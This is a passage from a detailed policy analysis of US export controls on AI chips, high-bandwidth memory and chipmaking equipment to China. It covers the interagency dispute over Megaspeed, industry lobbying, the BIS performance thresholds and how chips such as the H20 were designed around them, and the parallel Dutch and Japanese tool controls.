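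Defenders of the revenue argument answer that subsidies alone did not make Chinese companies buy Chinese chips. They say the controls left these companies with no better choice than Huawei, which uses their money and bug reports to improve. That seems right about AI chips, though how fast Huawei can improve also depends on whether its foundries can get foreign machines. The two kinds of control can work against each other, because a ban on chips raises demand for the Chinese substitutes that a ban on tools makes harder to produce.

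| Aim | Sell a chip one generation old? | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Deny military uses | Only to buyers that officials can check | Screening of customers and their uses |
| Keep the largest possible lead | No | A fixed limit, plus controls on tools |
| Stay a couple of generations ahead | Not yet | A limit that rises on schedule |
| Slow China's most capable AI | Only in small numbers | Total computing, including rented chips |
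| Keep developers on American chips | Yes, if it beats Huawei's best | A limit tied to Chinese products |
| Protect revenue, avoid substitution | Yes | Few controls, shared with allies |

### Treasury against Commerce

The White House security staff and the Defense Department have usually supported the strictest aims, while Commerce has had to weigh them against exports. Under Trump this became an open fight over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Catalini and Rugaber, in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*, called this an unusually public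 rebuke of a fellow cabinet member.

Officials told Curi and Caputo (2026, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*) that Lutnick had resisted pressure to act since the fall of 2025 because he feared escalating the trade war. The officials also said Bessent challenged him about it in the White House Situation Room, but Commerce denies that this conversation took place. Commerce and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Justice later took the lead. Trump said he understood both sides and suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

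If the sources are right, Lutnick wanted to keep the peace in trade talks, which was not on the list of aims. That motive is a reason to put off almost any restriction. Keeping Chinese developers on American chips, by contrast, is a reason to sell to Chinese companies openly, but not to leave a suspected smuggler unlisted. In another episode, Lutnick seems to have been more concerned about sales. Rogelberg cites a *New York Times* report that officials had asked the cloud company Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to China's Tencent. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told them that Lutnick objected because canceling would halt the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

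Two days after Bessent's interview, BIS released the rule on remote access and credited the text to Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury's role was unusual, and it is stranger still for an agency to announce that other offices told it what to write. BIS normally drafts its own rules and consults Defense, State and Energy, while Treasury usually handles financial sanctions and screens foreign investment. Even on the Entity List, Curi and Caputo explain, Commerce leads a committee of those same three departments and consults Treasury only when appropriate.

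BIS gave no reason for the wording. Commerce may have been distancing itself from a measure it did not want, one day before Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Or Treasury and the security staff may have insisted on the credit after a week of accusations that Commerce was too soft. Either way, the officials who wrote the rule do not run it, because it is still part of BIS's regulations. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers will face more safeguards.

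Marco Rubio led both the State Department and the National Security Council, so the two were not independent voices in this dispute. He had drafted a memo on Megaspeed that, according to one of Curi and Caputo's sources, Lutnick received in person. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate Banking Committee has since authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

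### Companies, AI labs and think tanks

Nvidia has been the most visible opponent of tight limits on chip sales. AMD sells competing chips and has a similar interest in the Chinese market. American toolmakers mostly ask Washington to get allies to adopt the same controls, because a ban that applies only to American companies sends their Chinese customers to Japanese and Dutch rivals.

Cloud companies have mixed interests. They compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips, but some also rent chips to Chinese customers. Microsoft and Oracle criticized the AI Diffusion Rule for limiting where they could build. The November 2026 rule exempts customers headquartered in the United States, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over foreign competitors.

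Anthropic has lobbied BIS on export controls, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Its position is consistent with both its warnings about powerful AI and its business interests, since Chinese labs compete with it for customers and chips.

Think tanks have supplied arguments to both camps. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies described the October 2022 rules as an attempt to strangle large parts of China's technology industry, and his interpretation shaped much of the later debate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation has warned that losing Chinese customers would lead American chipmakers to spend less on research.

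Nvidia did little lobbying in Washington until recently. It spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025, according to Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories*. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $16.62 million in 2025. AMD spent $1.5 million in the third quarter of that year, and Axios notes that Anthropic passed $1 million in a quarter for the first time. Stan (2026) found in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic was spending more than Nvidia by the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

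These sums are at best a rough guide, because companies disclose a quarterly total and a list of issues, but not how much they spent on each. For the AI labs, export controls are one issue among many. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* attributes a much larger effort to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. But Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find $3.7 million of CBS's $10.5 million total in the public filings.

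Access to officials may matter more than money here. CBS's sources said that Teter spoke with officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. In December 2025, Congress left a measure giving American customers first claim on advanced chips out of the annual defense bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described this as a lobbying win for Nvidia. A month later, BIS included a weaker form of the same idea in the certification it requires for H200 sales to China.

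## Deciding which chips need a license

To control "advanced AI chips", BIS has to define them with numerical limits that an exporter can check against a datasheet. Chip designers can use the same limits to design chips that fall just below them. Nvidia did this for the Chinese market after BIS set limits in October 2022, and again after BIS changed them in October 2023.

### From letters to a public rule

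The chip controls began with "is-informed" letters to individual companies. On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send China or Russia its A100, then its main data center chip, or the forthcoming H100. The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of Chinese sales in that quarter were at risk. AMD received similar instructions covering its MI250, but believed they did not cover the older MI100.

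Six weeks later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied the same idea to every company. The rule created ECCN 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers containing them, and required a license to send either to China, usually with a presumption of denial. It also restricted many items going into Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing (or 200 of 32-bit) within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a 4,000-square-foot room with a ten-foot ceiling. Other provisions covered chipmaking machines, Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips, and foreign-made goods, including those bound for 28 organizations already on the Entity List.

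BIS put the machine controls into effect on October 7, the limits on help from Americans on October 12, and the chip controls on October 21. It expected the new chip and computer entries to add 1,600 license applications a year.

### The first test: speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth

Under the 2022 rule, a chip fell within 3A090 only if it met both of these conditions:

- trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation ≥ 4,800
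- data transfer to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s)

The score multiplies a chip's speed by bit length because AI chips can work at several levels of precision. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can often do 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a score of 4,800. Without the multiplication, the score would depend on which speed the chip's maker chose to advertise. If the results differ between levels of precision, the exporter must use the highest.

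The thresholds closely match the A100's specifications. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by 16, and its links to other chips carry 600 GB/s. Link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results at every step, so slow links leave them idle. The link-speed condition also kept gaming cards out of the rule. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale that same month, was faster than the A100 by this measure but had no fast links to other chips.

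A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by reducing link speed alone. In November 2022 it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023. It matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic, but its links were cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Nvidia could legally sell both chips in China without a license.

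Developers could avoid much of the slowdown from the slower links by arranging the work so that less data passed between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication. By October 2023, BIS had concluded that some chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### Total processing performance and density

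BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the bandwidth condition. BIS said in its reply to one comment that it was keeping the condition, but the new text of 3A090 does not include it, and the National Law Review reported its removal.

BIS also clarified how it measures a chip's speed. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule did not define "operation", which has no consistent meaning in the industry. The new measure, total processing performance (TPP), counts only multiply-accumulates, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These make up most of the arithmetic in AI models.

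TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The 2 in the TPP formula reflects the industry practice of counting one multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is now that of the multiplication's inputs. Under the 2022 wording, an exporter could have counted a 16-bit multiplication with a 32-bit running total as a 32-bit operation, which would have doubled the chip's score. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, which lets makers advertise twice the speed, but TPP excludes this speedup.

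The second new measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

BIS added the density limit to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips that would be equally powerful together. Suppose Nvidia had divided an H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, into four chips. Each would have had a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 threshold, but the same density as the original, far above the new limit. Only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 can still avoid control, because no density limit applies to it. But a company would have to divide the H100 into ten pieces to get below 1,600, and its customers would have to connect them all.

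The rule sorted chips into two bands, with two ways into each:

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The license requirement then depends on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. A data center chip in 3A090.a needs a license. One in 3A090.b could qualify for a new license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. To use it for China, the exporter needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and the other departments then had 25 days to object. The exception did not cover military buyers or uses.

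Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips, fall outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, regardless of their density. At 4,800 or above they were controlled, but exporters could use the notification exception. BIS needed a distinction like this once it dropped the bandwidth test, which had kept gaming cards outside the controls. Its weakness is that "marketed" depends on how a company presents its product, and a buyer can still put a gaming card in a server.

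### Four chips under the 2023 rule

These calculations use Nvidia's published speeds and die areas. The H100 here is the version for large servers, and the H20's die is the same size as the H100's.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a, license needed |
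| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a, license needed |
| H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside both bands |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 8 | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, but eligible for notification |

The A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the A100 and H100, so the rule covered them too. Nvidia stayed under the limit for gaming cards by selling China a slower one, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,710. Its successor, the RTX 5090 D, has a TPP of about 4,750.

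Nvidia designed the H20 for data centers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. If its TPP had reached 2,400, its performance density of 2.9 would have put it in 3A090.b. Below 2,400, the density limit is 3.2, and the H20 is about 9 percent under it.

The density limits explain the chip's odd design. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon to get its density below 1.6. Standard lithography machines can print a die of only about 858 square millimeters, so 2,400 is in practice a ceiling for any data center chip with a single die. Just below that ceiling, a chip with a TPP of 2,368 still needs more than 740 square millimeters to keep its density under 3.2. Nvidia therefore used about as much silicon as in an H100 to deliver 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

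Since BIS no longer limited the speed of links between chips, Nvidia could also give the H20 the full 900 GB/s link speed that it had reduced on the H800. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's.

### Why memory matters for running a model

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, but not how fast it can fetch data from memory. Neither the 2022 test nor the 2023 test included memory speed, and the 2022 bandwidth condition expressly excluded traffic between the processor and its working memory. Leaving out memory speed matters much more when a chip is generating text than when it is training a model, because in training it can do a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches.

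A language model generates text one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. If the model has 70 billion weights and each takes up one byte, that means reading 70 gigabytes per token. For a single user, the maximum speed is therefore

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

The H100's memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s limits it to 48 tokens per second, while the H20's 4,000 GB/s allows up to 57. The H20 takes less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token, about 140 billion operations, but 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights. The H20 can therefore be almost 20 percent faster than the H100 at this job, despite having 15 percent of its TPP.

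The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. In this simple model, the H20 runs short of computing power at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at about 295. The H100 is also much faster at reading a long prompt, since it can process many tokens together. But long conversations use more memory bandwidth, because the chip must also fetch stored data about the earlier text for each user. The H20 was a poor substitute for the H100 for training a large model from scratch, but it was good for much of the work of running one.

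Running models is also part of training them, because developers now improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results. A large share of the training effort therefore goes into generating text. When the government restricted the H20 by letter in April 2025, it also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two.

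### The control on high-bandwidth memory

BIS had already added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself to the control list, as 3A090.c, in December 2024. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* called HBM "critical for AI applications". HBM's stacked chips sit so close to the processor that thousands of short connections can link the two.

The measure works much like performance density:

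memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimeters

The control applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* criticizes such limits as hard to judge without knowing the areas used in the calculation. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, can deliver 819 GB/s. If it covers about 110 square millimeters, its density is about 7.4 GB/s per square millimeter, more than three times the limit. A stack of that size could deliver no more than about 220 GB/s without falling under the control.

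The license requirement covers China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that BIS presumes approval if neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, and presumes denial otherwise. A Western company's plant in China therefore has a good chance of getting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while a Chinese company has very little chance.

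BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets chip companies keep using packaging plants in China. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, and the memory's density must be below 3.3, which rules out the HBM3 in the example. The packaging plant can't make advanced-node chips. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), if the number of memory units sent to a plant differs by more than 1 percent from the number returned in finished chips, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more. If it can't, it must report to BIS within 60 days.

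The entry does not cover memory already packaged with an AI processor, so an H20 could still be shipped to China with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached. The control most affected Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, which need separate stacks for their own processors. It is closer to the controls on chipmaking machines than to those on finished chips because it makes Chinese substitutes harder to produce. According to The Next Platform, it also benefited Nvidia and AMD, which could buy the memory that China no longer got.

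### Total DRAM bandwidth

In January 2026, BIS began to consider memory speed when judging applications to export finished chips. Its case-by-case review for China, described earlier, is open only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM and in ordinary graphics cards. Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined bandwidth between the processor and all its DRAM, whether or not they share a package.

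The definition makes it hard for designers to leave memory traffic uncounted. If a chip reaches some of its memory through its general links to other devices, the exporter can choose to count that traffic as memory bandwidth or as "interconnect bandwidth", but must count it as one of them. BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth as a measure in 2023. Exporters must now report it, along with memory capacity and peak power, but it has no limit of its own.

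BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's published figures give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

This rule makes it much harder to repeat the H20 strategy. BIS said the policy covers chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. And if Nvidia designed a new chip only for China, the chip would have no American sales, so its allowance under the 50 percent cap would be zero.

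### Should the limits move?

None of these revisions changed the 4,800 threshold, which was 96 percent of the A100's TPP in 2022 but is only about 13 percent of the B200's. BIS has so far had more trouble choosing what to measure than where to set the limit. Nvidia got around the bandwidth test within weeks, and BIS took about a year to replace it. The TPP and density limits that followed did not cover a chip with little computing power but very fast memory.

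A fixed limit lets designers know years in advance what they can sell, and it becomes stricter relative to the best chips without officials having to agree on a new rule. But it also covers more ordinary products each year, as the 1990s limits on computers did. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a higher TPP than the chip that inspired the controls. BIS wrote the exclusion for gaming chips so that the rule would not "increasingly control" them, but gave the exclusion a fixed TPP ceiling of 4,800, which new gaming cards continue to exceed.

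A fixed limit can also fall below the performance of chips China makes itself. Analysts usually estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 12,800. Refusing to sell China a chip with a TPP of 5,000 then does less to limit the quality of the chips it can get, though it may still limit the quantity.

Tying the limit to the best American chip would solve some of this, but Nvidia could then loosen the controls by launching a new product. A limit based on Huawei's best chip would follow the competition more closely. Officials would need reliable estimates of how well that chip performs and how many Huawei can make, because a handful of excellent Huawei chips would be a weak reason to let Nvidia sell a million. BIS told companies in its 2023 rule that it would review the controls regularly and that their parameters "may need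 to be reevaluated", but it did not commit to a schedule or formula.

In its January 2026 rule, BIS took a third approach, leaving the control list unchanged but relaxing its review of some applications. Exporters still have to apply for each license, and officials can still refuse. That seems better than raising the limit for everyone, because BIS keeps a record of who wants the chips and can attach conditions. But it also creates uncertainty for exporters. In 2023, Nvidia could work out from the published limits that the H20 would not need a license, but it cannot work out in the same way whether BIS will approve a sale of H200s.

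## Controlling chipmaking machines and chip design software

A ban on selling AI chips to China becomes much less effective once Chinese factories can make equally good ones. In its December 2024 rule, BIS described domestic production as "another means to obtain" the chips it was trying to withhold. A chipmaking machine can also help produce chips for many years, so it can add far more to China's supply than a single smuggled processor. The United States therefore controls chipmaking machines, their components and chip design software.

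The United States has less power over chipmaking machines than over AI chips because two of the five largest equipment makers are foreign. ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese, while Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American.

### How a factory makes a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film. The fab adds a light-sensitive coating, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. An etching machine then cuts the pattern into the film. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and inspection machines check for defects so that the fab doesn't keep working on a faulty wafer. An advanced chip takes hundreds of these steps.

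Lithography is the hardest step to copy. ASML has about 83 percent of the lithography market, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report based on records from all five toolmakers. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer-wavelength light. The best of these, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

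A fab without EUV can split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another. SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips for Huawei by 2023 without EUV. Each extra pattern needs more deposition and etching, and each extra step can spoil some chips. Controls on deposition and etching machines therefore matter more when a country has no EUV machines.

### Listed machines and restricted fabs

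BIS lists more than three dozen types of machine that fabs use only for advanced production. An exporter needs a license to send one anywhere in China, whoever the buyer is.

The list describes machines by what they can do. In December 2024, for example, BIS added etching machines for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link the layers of stacked memory. An etcher is covered if it is designed to cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometers a minute, with less than 2 percent variation. BIS chose these figures to cover machines suited to mass production of advanced packages and exclude machines for older packages. It also removed a vacuum-level condition from two entries for deposition machines, because the pressure varies between machines that do the same job.

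BIS uses a different kind of control for fabs that make advanced-node chips. An exporter who knows that an item will go to such a fab in China needs a license for anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary machines and spare parts that other Chinese factories can buy freely. The definition of an advanced-node chip therefore decides which factories lose access to American supplies. Holland & Knight (2024) set out the thresholds in the December 2024 rule:

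| Type of chip | What makes it "advanced-node" |
|---|---|
| Logic, which does calculations | Non-planar transistors, or a 16/14-nanometer process or smaller |
| NAND, which keeps data without power | 128 or more layers |
| DRAM, a computer's working memory | A memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers, or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter |

Non-planar transistors rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat on it. The nanometer figures are now mostly names for generations of technology, so they don't match the size of any one part of the chip.

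For DRAM, BIS had previously used a limit of 18 nanometers on half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeating lines. BIS found that memory makers could pack cells more tightly, or stack chips, without reaching that limit. The density test covers such chips. A 16-gigabyte stack of HBM3 holds 128 gigabits, and if it covers about 110 square millimeters, its density is about 1.2 gigabits per square millimeter, four times the density limit. (The rule's note on measuring density uses gigabytes, which would make the result eight times smaller.) BIS widened the DRAM definition again in January 2025.

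BIS treats each building as a separate fab, so a company can make restricted chips in one building and ordinary chips in the next. The December 2024 rule added a warning about buildings connected so that wafers can pass between them. An exporter must treat both buildings as advanced unless it can show that the destination building is not advanced, and BIS directs exporters to ask for an advisory opinion.

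"Node-agnostic" machines, which can make both advanced and older chips, need a license only if they are going to a restricted buyer, so another Chinese company can order one legally and later pass it on to a restricted one. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants to close this gap by requiring licenses throughout China for every machine that can process 300-millimeter wafers, the size that modern fabs use. This would be much easier to enforce than a rule that requires judging each factory, but it would also affect factories making chips for cars and appliances, which BIS has tried to spare.

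Another provision applies to Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines. A supplier needs a license to send them any item on the control list if it is for developing or producing specified equipment, even if the item is first built into a foreign-made part. In December 2024, BIS extended this provision to more types of equipment. It also stopped distinguishing between machines that make chips and machines that package them, because a buyer could claim to be building one kind and then build the other.

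Parts can be as hard to replace as whole machines. ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from a single supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, and has told investors that it would effectively be unable to do business if it lost that supply for long. The committee therefore wants China-wide controls on important components too.

### The Netherlands and Japan

The October 2022 rules restricted American toolmakers months before their foreign rivals faced similar limits. The United States persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to act too. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and a Dutch rule covering ASML's more advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models, followed in September. Chinese fabs had most of a year to buy this equipment before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect.

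The Dutch rule worked on the machines it covered. Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024. But orders for the NXT:1980i, an older model that can also make 7-nanometer chips, nearly tripled. Sales of that machine needed an American license only if it was going to certain advanced fabs, so Chinese companies bought it for factories that said they made older chips. ASML's sales, as reported by the House Select Committee on the CCP, show how heavily China was buying:

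| China's share of ASML machines sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV and other dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

These are shares of the number of machines. China's share of ASML's revenue was lower, at 36 percent in 2024, because the EUV machines that ASML sells elsewhere cost far more.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan now have similar lists of machines that need a license to be sold to anyone in China. Their rules differ mostly on named companies and services. American toolmakers need licenses to sell most things to a Chinese company on the Entity List, while the Dutch and Japanese restrict only some tools for some customers. In 2024, the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time. Tokyo Electron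 sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The American total had fallen by 56 percent since 2022, while the combined Dutch and Japanese total had more than tripled.

The committee concluded that foreign toolmakers were profiting from limits on American ones. Tokyo Electron's sales support that conclusion, because the company competes directly with all three American companies. ASML's sales are weaker evidence, since no American company makes comparable lithography machines. The committee also defined restricted companies broadly, including companies on Treasury and Defense Department lists that do not themselves create an export license requirement.

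### The December 2024 package

On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close several of these gaps. It issued new controls on machines, software and high-bandwidth memory, added 140 organizations to the Entity List, and extended American jurisdiction over some equipment made abroad. BIS summarized the new equipment controls as covering "certain etch, deposition, lithography, ion implantation, annealing, metrology and inspection, and cleaning tools". Annealing machines heat a wafer to repair or change its material, and metrology machines measure the tiny features on it.

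Several new entries covered equipment for making memory, which had become a bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. Besides the etching machines for stacked memory, BIS listed machines that thin the back of a wafer to expose its vertical connections. It also listed machines that coat the inside of holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide, a technique for future three-dimensional DRAM. BIS was trying to restrict this equipment before Chinese fabs needed it in large numbers, when a control is most likely to work.

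The package covered software that makes advanced machines more productive or lets older machines make advanced chips. Better software can partly make up for a missing machine, for example by correcting small errors in how successive patterns line up.

Allies and toolmakers won important concessions. The new jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, so it mostly affected factories in places such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel. Bloomberg reported shortly before publication that officials had scaled back earlier plans after months of talks with allies and lobbying by American toolmakers, who warned of severe damage to their businesses. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, did not appear on the Entity List. The control on advanced fabs still applied to it, but suppliers had to work out themselves which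 of its factories were covered.

BIS also created an exception that lets a restricted fab buy equipment for making older chips if the fab's Entity List entry allows it, but only one company's entry did. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report when it installs the equipment, and confirm every year that the fab is not using it for advanced chips. These conditions resemble the monitoring that governments once required for supercomputers.

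Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule lists changes for data centers, chip exports and foundries, but no new controls on chipmaking machines. A temporary BIS license that lets American and allied toolmakers have some parts made in China was due to expire on December 31, 2026.

### Servicing and spare parts

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, replacement parts and software updates, and much of this work requires the manufacturer's engineers. Restrictions on servicing can therefore weaken a fab that already has its machines, which a ban on new sales cannot do. American toolmakers need a license to service equipment in China's advanced fabs, and a separate rule restricts what American engineers may do there, even if they work for a foreign company.

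When the House Select Committee on the CCP reported in October 2025, no American ally had limits on servicing restricted companies comparable to those of the United States. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for several American licenses to send items to its repair subsidiaries in China and to two chip companies, SwaySure and SiEn, that the committee linked to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw. But ASML could generally send parts from the Netherlands without American permission, so these delays did not necessarily prevent repairs.

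Chinese companies can also ask for service under another name. The December 2024 rule described several warning signs that suppliers must resolve before going ahead:

- A new customer has the same senior managers or lead engineers as a company on the Entity List, particularly if the supplier used to provide that company with similar items or services.
- A new customer asks for a part or service that the supplier designed for a company now on the list.
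- Someone has altered a machine for more advanced work since its export.
- The supplier cannot tell whether the machine had the license it needed when it left its country of origin.

These checks depend on what toolmakers know about their machines, which is usually a lot. But a fab can stockpile parts, take them from spare machines or train its own engineers, so a servicing ban is likely to hurt slowly. The new equipment rules could also do little about machines that Chinese companies had already stored. BIS confirmed that a fab needs no license under these rules to move a machine out of a Chinese warehouse if the fab was the intended user when the machine was exported.

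### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

Samsung makes NAND memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC has a foundry in Nanjing. All three had production in China that fell within the advanced-node definitions, so the 2022 rules could have cut their plants off from American equipment, but BIS gave them one-year permissions. In October 2023, BIS let Samsung and SK Hynix bring in approved equipment indefinitely as validated end users, and it gave TSMC similar approval in 2024.

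The Trump administration ended this arrangement. In late August 2025, BIS announced that the Korean companies would lose their status on December 31, and TSMC learned that it would too. BIS said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. By the start of 2026, all three companies had annual licenses.

An annual license lets the US government reconsider each year, and makes it easier to stop a plant from slowly moving to more advanced production. But the companies have to predict which parts they will need, and can't be sure of getting the next license. If the plants fall too far behind, Chinese memory makers such as CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) could take some of their customers, which would defeat part of the purpose of the controls.

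The Korean companies are preparing for tighter rules in ways that seem to conflict. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* that the companies were replacing some Chinese machines with Korean and American ones. A month later, the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that they were testing Chinese machines, which cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones, in case Washington further restricted equipment and repairs. Both reports could be true if the companies want to keep Chinese tools out of the supply chain for some plants and have them as a fallback for others.

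### How much China buys

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. That was 39 percent of the toolmakers' total revenue, and most of it came from state-owned companies. China supplied 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36 percent of Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The committee's figures imply a share of about 42 percent for Lam.

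Lam earned $2.89 billion in China, or 35 percent of its revenue, in the quarter that ended on September 27, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). That share was up from 26 percent in the previous quarter but down from 43 percent a year earlier. Lam said export rules had already reduced its revenue from China and might reduce it further.

Some of the growth before 2025 came from companies that the United States had not yet restricted. Lam's sales to Chinese companies already on a restricted list fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024, while its sales to companies added to the lists by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that newer firms were buying for the same national effort, though it did not accuse Lam of breaking any law.

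BIS also approved many sales to restricted companies. One toolmaker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110, denied 22, returned 32 without a decision and had not yet decided the other 32. It approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications and denied 5. The lenient terms of SMIC's 2020 listing allowed officials to approve machines for older chips, and the committee thought the approved machines were very unlikely to be advanced.

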